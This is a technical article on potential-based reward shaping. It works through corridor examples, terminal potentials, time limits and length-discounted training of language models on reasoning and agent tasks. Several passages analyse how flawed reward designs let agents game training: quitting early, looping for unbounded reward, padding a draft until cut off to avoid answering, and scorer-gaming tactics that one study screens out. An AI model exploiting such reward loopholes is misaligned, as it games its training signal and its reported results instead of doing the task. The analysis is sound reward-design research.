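Now let the return be undiscounted (g = 1) and the shaping discount be 0.9, with the original potentials of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Without shaping, the direct walk and a detour that turns back once both return 1. With shaping, the direct walk returns 0.34 and the detour 0.22, because the detour passes through two more cells and loses a tenth of the potential in each. The shaping breaks the tie in favour of the shorter route, which many designers would welcome.

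The same penalty can make an agent quit. Suppose the agent in A can end the episode without a task reward. With the potentials ten times larger, quitting gives a return of −5, while walking to the goal gives −5 − 1.6 + 1 = −5.6, because the penalties for B and C exceed the reward. The agent therefore quits, though quitting is the worse choice in the original task. This matters for text because a language model can end its answer at any point.

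With negative potentials, a round trip adds reward instead of subtracting it. If A has a potential of −5 and B of −3, and the discounts are still k = 0.9 and g = 1, stepping from A to B adds 2.3 and stepping back subtracts 1.5. Each round trip therefore adds 0.8, and because g = 1, the agent can accumulate unlimited reward by repeating it. Under these discounts, the same problem would arise if a designer used minus the distance to the goal as the potential, as Ng and colleagues did on their grid.

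### Standing still under correct shaping

Even when k and g are equal, an agent that stays where it is receives a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is a small loss at each step if the potential is positive. In cell B of the enlarged corridor, the loss is 0.7 per step, and an agent that stayed there forever would lose a discounted total of 7, exactly the potential of the cell. Plain differences omit this loss, so the agent keeps the gain for as long as it stays away from the goal.

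With a negative potential, standing still earns a small reward instead. The sign of the potential doesn't change the best policy, but it affects a learner that has just started and judges actions largely by their immediate rewards. If all its estimates start at zero, a negative potential makes standing still look better than any untried action, so the learner may keep doing it for some time, whereas a positive potential makes standing still look worse and leads the learner to try other actions.

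The shaping reward can also have the wrong sign when the potential changes only slightly. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) works out when this happens. With positive potentials, an improvement smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ produces a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 100, the potential has to rise by more than about 1.01 in one step for the shaping reward to be positive. With negative potentials, a decline smaller than |Φ(s)|(1 − γ)/γ produces a positive reward.

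Their remedy is to shift the potential by a constant. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state raises the reward for every move between such states by b, without changing the order of the states by potential. The designer can then choose b so that moves to higher potential look better than the learner's initial estimates and moves to lower potential look worse.

They tested the idea on a square grid with a reward only at the goal and γ = 0.95, starting the learner's estimates at −1, 0 or +1. For each starting value, only the matching constant shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps, even though the potential was an ideal guide based on the distance to the goal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) notes that a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states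 and actions to find a goal. In a deterministic environment, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time.

Müller and Kudenko then trained neural networks on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, and every step gives a reward of −1. Agents solved this task reliably only with shifts of b = 0 and b = 1, and did best with b = 1. In Cart Pole, which gives a reward of 1 for every step that a pole stays upright, shifts of zero or less helped, but agents with positive shifts scored close to zero. A positive b lowers the potentials, by 100 for b = 1 at γ = 0.99. Moving into a final state, whose potential must stay at zero, then gives a shaping reward of about 100. In total, the shaping rewards favour no policy over another, but early in training this one strongly encourages the agent to drop the pole.

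### A deliberate mismatch: the reasoning tax

Reasoning models tend to write long answers, and every token takes computing time, so some developers want their shaping to change the policy. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a shaping discount below the return discount. It leaves the reward for a correct answer undiscounted and lowers the shaping discount from 1 to 0.9 as a piece of text gets longer.

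Their training program cuts each solution into segments, 8 for the smaller models and 16 for the larger one, at points where the model is very uncertain about its next token. At each cut it has the model answer immediately, several times over, and takes the share of correct answers as the potential. A segment of L tokens gets the discount

k = max(0.9, 1 − 0.1 × L/L_ref),

where L_ref is a reference length that the designer sets. The training signal for the segment is

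A = R + 0.3 × (kΦ(s′) − Φ(s)),

where R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

The shaping part equals the plain gain in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), minus (1 − k)Φ(s′). Ai and colleagues call this deduction a "reasoning tax" and approximate it with the potential at the start of the segment. The deduction grows with the segment's length and the chance of success. Suppose a segment is long enough to bring k down to 0.9. If it raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.25, the shaping part is 0.225, before the weight of 0.3. The same gain from a starting chance of 0.625 gives only 0.1625. The model can therefore explore at length while its chance of success is low, but loses more reward for long passages once it is close to an answer.

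A discount that varies with length would be compatible with the shaping theorem if the return used it too. The cancellation requires the two discounts to match at every step, but their shared value can change from one step to the next. Here the reward for the answer is not discounted for length, so the mismatch term, summed over all the segments, remains.

Without policy invariance, Ai and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee they call task consistency, which means that every correct solution has a higher total reward than every incorrect one. For an incorrect solution, R is 0 and the shaping terms add up to at most their weight, α, because the potential can rise by at most 1 and discounting only lowers the sum. For a correct solution, R is 1, and they take as the worst case a single segment in which the potential falls from 1 to 0, for a total of 1 − α. The correct solution has the higher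 total if 1 − α > α, so α must be below 0.5, and they use 0.3.

The total in this proof includes R once for every segment, so a correct solution in eight segments has an outcome reward of 8. If R counted only once, the bound would get worse with every segment, because the taxes would accumulate while the reward stayed the same. With 16 segments and α = 0.3, a correct solution could score as little as 0.25 and an incorrect one as much as 0.3. The correct solution would score that low only with a very strange potential that stays at 1 and then drops to 0 on a correct answer, but the proof allows it.

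Task consistency also compares single solutions, but a policy produces a mix of correct and incorrect ones. The penalty on a segment is at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the outcome reward is 1, so training could favour a policy that is about three percentage points less accurate if its segments are short enough to avoid the penalty.

Accuracy rose in the experiments, in which Ai and colleagues trained three models on mathematics and compared their method with two others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT) adds a bonus based on the estimated chance of success but has no length discount. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the average number of tokens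 per answer.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE's answers are 23 to 32 per cent shorter than GRPO's. MRT achieves much of that saving without a length discount, and SHAPE's answers are only 10 or 11 per cent shorter than MRT's. SHAPE also differs from MRT in rewarding the change in potential over each segment, in where it cuts the text, and in how it spreads credit over the tokens in a segment. The ablations vary the lower limit of the discount but don't include a version with k fixed at 1, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from the mismatch.

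The results show that the penalty has to depend on segment length. With k fixed at 0.9 for every segment, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used 6,955 tokens per answer on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 6,164 with the length-dependent discount. This makes sense because the number of segments hardly varies, and a fixed discount penalizes a long segment no more than a short one.

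A lower limit of 0.7 shortened answers to 4,580 tokens, but accuracy collapsed. Ai and colleagues conclude that the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the discount penalty, and they call the collapse "mathematically inevitable" at that setting because the shaping reward changes sign. A segment that raises the chance of success from 7/8 to 1 gets a positive shaping reward only if k is above 0.875, and with k = 0.7 even a rise from 5/8 to 7/8 gets −0.013. But their results don't support such a sharp threshold, since a limit of 0.8 is also below 0.875 and lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME by less than one point. The training signal also includes the outcome reward, so such a segment still gets a positive total when the solution is correct. A low discount factor clearly encourages the model to stop early, but the sign of the shaping reward alone doesn't determine when that effect becomes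 too strong.

### Discounting the reward for the answer

Discounting the outcome reward can also shorten answers, without using a potential. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. A wrong answer gets no reward at any length, so only correct answers lose reward for being long. SHAPE's penalty, however, also applies to failed attempts that looked promising along the way.

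Ayoub and colleagues show that a discount close enough to 1 needn't cost any accuracy. Let p be a policy's chance of success and L the average length of its successful answers. For a small ε = 1 − γ, the discounted return is approximately

p × (1 − ε(L − 1)).

If ε is tiny, even a slight advantage in p outweighs any difference in length, so length matters only between equally accurate policies. A policy is called Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every such policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers on average.

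How close γ must be to 1 depends on the task. Their example has three policies. Two always succeed but take three or four steps, and one of these takes the longer path more often. The third stops after two steps and succeeds only with probability p. Suppose p is 0.9 and the better of the two reliable policies takes the longer path one time in five. At γ = 0.95, this reliable policy is worth 0.893 and the two-step policy 0.855. At γ = 0.9, the values are 0.794 and 0.81, so the policy that fails one time in ten now ranks higher. The ranking changes at about γ = 0.915.

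For text, the threshold for γ is much closer to 1. Suppose one policy is right 91 per cent of the time in 200 tokens and another is right 90 per cent of the time in 100 tokens. The more accurate policy has the higher expected discounted reward only if γ is above roughly 0.9999. If both answers are ten times longer, γ has to be above roughly 0.99999.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a suitable γ below 1 exists whenever the set of policies is finite. They also derive an explicit bound, but it approaches 1 faster than exponentially as the number of states grows, and a language model has a state for every text it could write. In practice, they search for the lowest γ that doesn't reduce training accuracy.

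With values chosen this way, answers got shorter and accuracy barely changed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's answers shrank from 218 tokens to 170, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1 per cent. Llama 3 8B's answers shrank from 125 tokens to 109, and its accuracy rose from 80.9 to 81.1 per cent. On the harder MATH benchmark, Qwen's answers shrank from 491 tokens to 385, and its accuracy fell from 64.8 to 64.6 per cent.

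Larger models sometimes became more accurate. Phi-4 rose from 51 to 61 per cent on the AMC 2023 competition with 37 per cent fewer tokens, though that test has only a few dozen problems. Its score on a set of olympiad problems fell by about one point. Ayoub and colleagues only considered discounts that had matched the undiscounted run in training, which made a result without losses more likely. In a separate sweep of γ on a smaller model, accuracy fell as the discount got stronger.

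Discounting the entire response, including the tags and the final answer, lowered the GSM8K score by between half a point and one point, because the model sometimes dropped the tags or left zeros off long numbers. Ayoub and colleagues therefore discount only the reasoning and don't discount the separate reward for correct formatting. They also penalise large departures from a recent copy of the model, so that it doesn't learn to stop early before it has learned to solve the problems.

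### Why language-model training usually sets γ to 1

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that most work on language models uses no discount because every answer ends, so the return is finite anyway. If the only reward comes at the end, the return with γ = 1 equals that reward, whatever the length of the answer. Any smaller γ favors short answers. Setting γ = 1 also removes the easiest way to get shaping wrong, because the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is then the correct shaping reward.

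Values of γ that work well in a game of a few hundred moves can shrink the final reward to almost nothing at the start of a long text. The table shows how much of a final reward of 1 remains at the first token after discounting.

| γ per token | 500 tokens later | 2,000 tokens later | 10,000 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.000000002 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
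| 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The discount weakens the signal most at the beginning of the answer, where the model usually decides how to approach the problem. It also makes a long correct answer worth less than a short one. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns less than a quarter as much as one of 500, so the model would earn more on average from 500-token answers that are right only a quarter of the time than from 2,000-token answers that are always right.

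The same effect appears when a step is a whole turn of an agent's work. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks across several applications. After every turn, their program reran the tests that define success and rewarded the change in the share of tests that passed. These rewards are plain differences, so they match the return only at γ = 1. They used γ = 1 and, for comparison, also trained with γ = 0.95, a default in an earlier method.

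With plain differences and a discounted return, the agents hurried, unlike the corridor agent. The corridor agent lingers to put off losing its potential at the goal, but these agents keep their final progress score, so an extra turn that changes nothing only delays the rewards still to come. Ma and colleagues prove that such a turn lowers the return of every earlier turn by (1 − γ) times the discounted value of those later rewards, or 5 per cent of that value at γ = 0.95. They call this a length tax.

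Discounting lowered success on AppWorld's standard test from 71.5 to 68.5 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 78.2 to 68.2 for the 9-billion one and from 78.7 to 65.1 for the 35-billion one. The exact losses at the two larger sizes are uncertain, because the discounted runs had standard deviations of about 6 and 7 points over three runs each. With discounting, the shortest attempt got the highest average credit in more than 90 per cent of the groups where every attempt succeeded. When Ma and colleagues recomputed the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this happened in 5 to 16 per cent of groups.

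Success rates fell proportionally most on hard tasks, because they need more turns. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the average attempt at a hard task shortened from 31 turns to 24, and the success rate fell by about half, from 19.4 to 9.8 per cent. On easy tasks, the success rate fell from 95.2 to 88.6 per cent. Over 30 turns, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the final reward to about a fifth of its value at the first turn. This is far from the nearly undiscounted region in which Ayoub and colleagues' theorem shows that accuracy is preserved.

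The preference for brevity among successful attempts explains only part of the loss. When Ma and colleagues discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded, the 9-billion model reached 73.6 per cent and the 35-billion one 74.3, well above the fully discounted runs but still below the runs at γ = 1. Their discount also applied to only half of the training signal. The other half compared whole attempts by their undiscounted totals, so at γ = 0.95 the two halves had different objectives.

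## What happens when an episode ends

Even when the two discounts match and the mismatch term vanishes, telescoping leaves two terms behind. After an episode of T steps,

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, but the agent can influence where it finishes. If the possible final states have different potentials, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards the agent for finishing in a high-potential state, regardless of the task reward there.

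### Two endings with different potentials

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example in which this term reverses the best policy. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to ending g₁ and another to ending g₂. The task reward is 0 at g₁ and 100 at g₂, so the agent should choose g₂. The designer, however, has assigned a potential of 1,000 to g₁ and only 10 to g₂. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

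| Ending | Task reward | Potential | Shaped return | Shaped return with terminal potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

The shaped agent prefers g₁ whenever 1,000γ is greater than 100 + 10γ, which means for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem for tasks that never end. In such a task, an agent that entered g₁ would stay there forever, and its small losses for standing still would cancel the gain from entering. When the episode stops at g₁, the agent keeps the gain and never incurs the losses. A terminal potential of zero removes the gain, and the last move then subtracts all the potential the agent has built up on the way.

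In a 2010 thesis, Grześ proposed a different fix, giving no shaping reward for the final move. This fails because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. Suppose the agent passes through a different state before each ending, and these two states have potentials of 1,000 and 10. With γ = 1 and no shaping reward for the last move, the agent keeps what it gained on entering that state, so the returns are 1,000 and 110. With a terminal potential of zero, the last move subtracts 1,000 or 10, and the returns are 0 and 100, the same as without shaping.

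Ng and colleagues required the shaping rewards in goal states to be zero when γ = 1. That requirement applies to actions taken from a goal state, and an episode that ends there has no such actions. Grześ points out that the goal's potential still enters the reward for the move into the goal. Bahrpeyma therefore credits the terminal condition to Grześ's 2017 paper and warns that a learned potential won't satisfy it automatically, so the programmer has to impose it.

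With γ = 1, the terminal potential need not be zero. Grześ proves that any constant C shared by all endings is safe, since every policy then collects the same C. With discounting, a nonzero C is no longer safe because it contributes γᵀC, which depends on the step T at which the episode ends. If C = 10 and γ = 0.9, finishing after two steps adds 8.1 and finishing after ten adds 3.5, which gives the agent an incentive to finish sooner.

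The same fault can create a new equilibrium when there are several agents. In a two-step game that Grześ analyses, two players can reach endings worth +10, −10 or +9. If the −10 ending has a large enough potential, both players have a reason to aim for it, and neither gains by deviating alone.

### Running out of time

Many episodes end because they reach a time limit. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, calls this truncation and distinguishes it from termination, where the state itself ends the episode. Its example is a car race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line is a termination, the agent can take the last bend so fast that it would crash just after the line, because nothing that happens there counts. If crossing the line is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

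The right treatment depends on whether the limit is part of the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a two-state example where it is. The agent gets no reward for waiting and a reward of 1 for jumping, but after it jumps it loses 1 at every step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can learn only if its state includes the time left. A language model's state includes all the text so far, so if the token limit is fixed, the state already determines, in principle, how many tokens are left. If the limit varies, it has to be in the prompt.

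A token limit is usually part of the task, in that the verifier scores a cut-off answer as it stands, typically at zero, and the episode ends there. The cut-off text is then a final state and needs the same terminal potential as a finished answer. Grześ applies this rule to any state in which an episode stops, even if other episodes pass through that state and use its ordinary potential.

An implementation can easily set the potential to zero after a stop token but not when the length limit ends the episode. Suppose the potential is an estimated chance of success, and the model has a draft rated 0.9 that is actually right 70 per cent of the time. If the model stops, its total reward is 0.7 − Φ(s₀) on average. If it pads the draft until the limit cuts it off, it keeps the 0.9 and its total is 0.9 − Φ(s₀), so it earns more by never answering.

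The other kind of limit exists only to make training convenient, for instance to restart a robot often so that it sees varied situations. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at such a limit, which means the learner uses its own estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards it didn't see. In their tests, a simulated one-legged robot trained this way on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. With a policy that maximised the distance covered in 300 steps, the robot typically dived forward at the end and fell.

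A learner that bootstraps needs a different potential at the cut. In the shaped task, the value of the last state is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), so the learner's estimate of the return is

rewards + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + γᵀ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = rewards + γᵀV(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

When a time limit truncates an episode and the learner still counts value beyond the cutoff, the leftover term cancels as long as s_T keeps its ordinary potential. Setting that potential to zero would subtract γᵀΦ(s_T) and penalise the agent for being in a promising state when time ran out. A zero potential is for learners that count nothing after the episode stops. Training code already has to make the same distinction for values. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of GPU routines for credit assignment, uses a value of zero after a termination and a separately supplied value after a truncation. Code that adds shaping rewards has to use the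 same flag to tell the two cases apart.

### On text, any step reward is a difference of potentials

For text, the terminal condition carries the entire guarantee. Take any reward for individual steps, however badly chosen, and define the potential of a piece of text as the total of the step rewards earned while writing it, starting from 0 at the prompt. If the next step earns r, then Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + r, and so

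r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is exactly a potential-based shaping reward with γ = 1. (With γ below 1, the same construction works if the potential after t steps is the discounted running total divided by γᵗ.)

The construction would fail in the four-cell chain because the running total on reaching cell 2 depends on how often the agent has paced back and forth. It works for text because each prefix has exactly one history. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) calls such processes tree-structured and contrasts them with a robot arm, which can reach the same position by many movements. *Calculus on MDPs* gives the general requirement that the reward must add up to the same total along any two paths of equal length that share a start and an end. Every reward on text meets this requirement because only one path leads to each state.

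Suppose a designer gives a model a reward of 0.1 for every "therefore" it writes. The potential of a text is then 0.1 times the word's count. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer with 50 uses of the word gets a total of 5, and a correct one with 10 uses gets 2. The reward has the potential-based form but still favors the wrong answer.

Finished answers have different potentials, and none of the protections from the earlier sections solves this problem. Potential-based rewards stop an agent from profiting by revisiting the same states, but a text never returns to an earlier state as it grows. The counterexample in the necessity proof needs two routes to the same state, which two different texts never reach. If the designer sets the potential after the stop token to zero, the stopping step subtracts 5 from the first answer's reward and 1 from the second's, and the shaping rewards sum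 to zero for both.

Step rewards on text are therefore safe for every outcome reward only if they add up to the same total for every answer to the same prompt, including answers that are cut off. The total may differ between prompts, since the model doesn't choose its prompt. A sum of positive prefix scores breaks this condition because its terminal potential grows with every step.

In Han and Hu's formulation, the stop token leads to an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives no reward. If all answers share one such state, the tree's branches do meet at the end, and a step reward again has the potential-based form only when its totals agree across answers.

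Several recent papers on language models state that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on a prediction of how much text remains. With a terminal potential of zero, the total shaping reward depends only on the prompt, so it does not favour short answers. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent, proves policy invariance for potentials that are zero at the last step. In its experiments the potential is zero everywhere, so the agent is rewarded only for the quality of the final result.

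*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) leaves a term at the end of the episode and still states a theorem that its reward preserves the set of optimal policies. The reward is zero for a wrong answer and 0.8 + 0.2q for a correct one, where q, between 0 and 1, comes from a model that scores reasoning quality. The theorem is too strong, because the original reward is the same for any two correct solutions, while the new one is higher for the solution with the higher q.

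Among policies that are sometimes wrong, a less accurate policy can earn more reward than a more accurate one. A policy that is right 90 per cent of the time with q = 0.9 earns 0.882, while one that is right 95 per cent of the time with q = 0.5 earns 0.855. Although the reward changes the objective, it produced higher accuracy in the experiments than training on correctness alone. The average mathematics score rose from 44.0 to 46.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 20.4 to 24.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

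### The case for keeping partial credit

A terminal potential of zero takes back all the partial credit. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, point out that if only the goal gives a reward, every episode that misses it then has the same return. In the corridor with potentials of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and γ = 1, an agent that runs out of time in cell C, one step from the goal, gets a return of −0.5, and so does an agent that never gets past B. If the final state keeps its potential, the first agent gets 0.4 and the second at most 0.2, so the learner can tell that C was closer.

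Cipollone and colleagues keep the terminal potential and recover the right policy by training two learners. They first solve a simplified version of the task, such as a map of rooms in place of a detailed floor plan, and use its optimal values as the potential for the full version. The two learners then train on the same experience. One receives the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the other receives only the original rewards and supplies the final policy. That policy provably converges to the optimum, because the shaping affects only which experience the agent collects.

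The proof requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn the best policy from actions that a different policy chose. It doesn't directly apply to methods like GRPO, which update a language model on answers it sampled itself.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, accept a changed objective instead. They train language-model agents on long computing tasks, such as building a clean database from six months of messy retail records. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail. In groups of eight, this happens 66 per cent of the time if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, and 92 per cent of the time if the probability is 0.01. An untrained Qwen3.8-27B model solved only about 3 per cent of their tasks. Potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of zero would not help, because it would give all the failures in a group the same total.

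In Hu and colleagues' tasks, the potential measures progress exactly. A program generates the complete, correct solution to a task, then corrupts the input files in known ways, so the correct result of every intermediate stage is known. After each turn, a scorer compares the agent's files with these results and computes a weighted sum between 0 and 1. Each stage can score no higher than the lowest-scoring stage it depends on, so correct-looking totals computed from a wrong table score 0. The potential is 0 for the untouched files and reaches 1 only when the files would pass the final check. Before admitting a task, Hu and colleagues confirm that 14 ways of gaming the scorer, such as copying the input, score 0.

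The total reward for an attempt is

R = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(s_T).

An attempt that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25, so the reward has the same task consistency as SHAPE's. An attempt that runs out of tokens without submitting also earns 0.25 × Φ(s_T), so leaving files unsubmitted never earns more than submitting them, unlike in the padded draft example.

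As with SHAPE, the guarantee doesn't extend to policies that succeed only some of the time. Suppose one policy passes 10 per cent of the time and its failures end at an average potential of 0.9, while another passes 20 per cent of the time and its failures end at 0.1. The first earns about 0.33 on average and the second 0.27, so training would favour the policy that passes half as often. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. This is a weak assurance for tasks where most models pass far less than 20 per cent of the time.

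The partial credit distinguishes between failed attempts. In a test on 12 versions of the database task, the untrained and trained 27-billion-parameter models each made eight attempts per version. All 192 attempts failed, including some in which the agent produced complete files but never submitted them. Pass-or-fail rewards would have been identical within each of the 24 groups of eight attempts, but the final potentials varied within every group.

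On most of the benchmarks, training raised the share of attempts that fully solved a task. The table gives the percentages before and after training. ALE-CM consists of 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. The figures for versions 3.0 and 4.0 cover subsets of 22 and 18 tasks, respectively.

| Base model | ALE-CM | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
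|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 → 7 | – | – | 17.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12 → 16 | 9 → 14 | 4 → 10 | 76.4 → 79.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | – | 20 → 27 | 29 → 37 | – |

With five attempts per task, the trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 28 per cent of the 18 tasks in ALE-CM, up from 17 per cent (two more tasks). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also averaged 28 per cent, but with only one attempt per task.

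To isolate the effect of the reward, Hu and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with only the pass-or-fail reward. Its mean graded score on ALE-CM stayed at 0.25 after training, while the version with partial credit reached 0.29. Each training step also took 16.7 GPU-hours, compared with 9.0 for the partial-credit version. In another version, the reward after every turn was the potential itself instead of the change in potential. That version also scored 0.29, but its attempts were longer and more of them ran out of space before submitting.

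The comparison shows that progress rewards helped on these tasks. It can't show how much of the gain came from letting failed attempts keep their partial credit, because no run gave the same per-turn rewards and then subtracted them at the end.

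## How shaping speeds up learning, and when it has no effect

Correct shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can help only by changing how the agent learns. The size of the benefit depends on the learning algorithm, and it is exactly zero for one that is widely used to train language models.

### Q-learning: a different starting guess

Like Sarsa, Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After a move from s to s′ that earns r, it changes the estimate by a fixed fraction of the error

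r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Wiewiora proved that shaping this algorithm has the same effect as changing its initial estimates. Take two learners with the same experiences. One starts from estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). At every update, both learners change their estimates by the same amount.

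The proof works update by update. Suppose the second learner's estimates are still exactly Φ higher than the first's in every state, as they are at the start. Its error on the next move is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

As in the Bellman equation, Φ(s′) can come out of the maximum, which leaves

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

This is the first learner's error, including the shaping reward. Equal errors produce equal changes, so the gap is still Φ after the update, and the same argument applies to the next update.

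In the three-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, both learners have the same error on the first move from A to B. The shaped learner's estimates start at zero, so its error equals the shaping reward, 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13. The unshaped learner gets no reward for the move, but its estimates start at 0.5 in A and 0.7 in B, so its error is also 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13.

The two learners must also choose actions in the same way, or their experiences will diverge. They will do so if the choice depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state. Rules that meet this condition include always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing the same with occasional random moves (ε-greedy), and the Boltzmann rule. A rule that picks actions in proportion to their estimates doesn't meet it. If the estimates are 1 and 2, this rule picks the better action twice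 as often, but adding a potential of 10 to both makes it pick the two almost equally often.

Wiewiora extended the result to Sarsa and related methods. The result requires a fixed potential, since one that changes during training has no equivalent set of starting estimates. In a small task, a programmer can skip the shaping reward and write the potential directly into the table of starting estimates. A neural network has no such table, so shaping is usually the easier way to supply them.

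A good starting guess saves time because it affects the agent's choices before it first reaches the goal. Without shaping, the first walk through the corridor changes only the estimate for the last move. With shaping, the first step from A to B already raises the estimate for that step, and the first step back lowers the estimate for going back.

Even a perfect potential can fail if the other initial estimates are badly chosen. Müller and Kudenko used V\* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where optimal moves therefore earned zero. Learners whose estimates started at −1 or +1 still did not converge within 100,000 steps. From +1, every action the agent tries looks worse than the ones it has not tried, so it has to work through all of them, often repeatedly. From −1, whichever action it tries first looks good, even a bad one. A start at zero worked quickly but took longer to settle, because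 untried actions looked as good as optimal ones. A start 0.01 away from zero solved this. (The paper gives the value as 0.01, but its reasoning requires −0.01.)

Their remedy, shifting the potential by a constant, works because it has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. Rescaling the potential can't replace this shift. If the goal gives a reward of 1, other moves give 0 and estimates start at zero, the potentials have to lie between 0 and 1. With a potential above 1, as in the enlarged corridor, the move into the goal has a negative total reward, which discourages an untrained agent from making it even though the shaping is correct. With a potential below 0, ending an episode away from the goal earns a positive reward.

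The shift can also mislead the learner, as it did in Cart Pole. When every step on the grid gave a reward of -1, runs with the matching shift either solved the task very quickly or did not solve it within 250,000 steps. In some runs, the agent kept returning to a place where the time limit had ended an episode, because the shift made ending there highly rewarding.

### Policy gradients: shaping as a baseline

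A policy-gradient learner that uses full returns has no estimates to initialise. It weights each action by the return-to-go, which already includes every later shaping reward. If the discounts match and the terminal potential is zero, these rewards telescope from step t to the end:

shaped Gₜ = Gₜ + γᵀ⁻ᵗΦ(s_T) − Φ(sₜ) = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ).

If the program discounts from the start of the episode instead of from step t, it subtracts γᵗΦ(sₜ). In either case, the amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so it is a baseline, which can change the noise in an update but not its average direction.

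To see why, write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. The update multiplies the return-to-go by ∇ log π(a | s), the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make that action more likely. Averaged over the policy's own choices, this direction is

Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Multiplying by Φ(s) leaves the average at zero. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), a paper on recovering rewards from demonstrations, gives this derivation for γ = 1. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove the equivalence with discounting and note that it needs a terminal potential of zero.

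Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions with rewards 3 and 1, and currently picks each with probability 0.5. For a standard policy with one parameter, ∇ log π is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second.

| Potential of the starting state | Update after the first action | Update after the second action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
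| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

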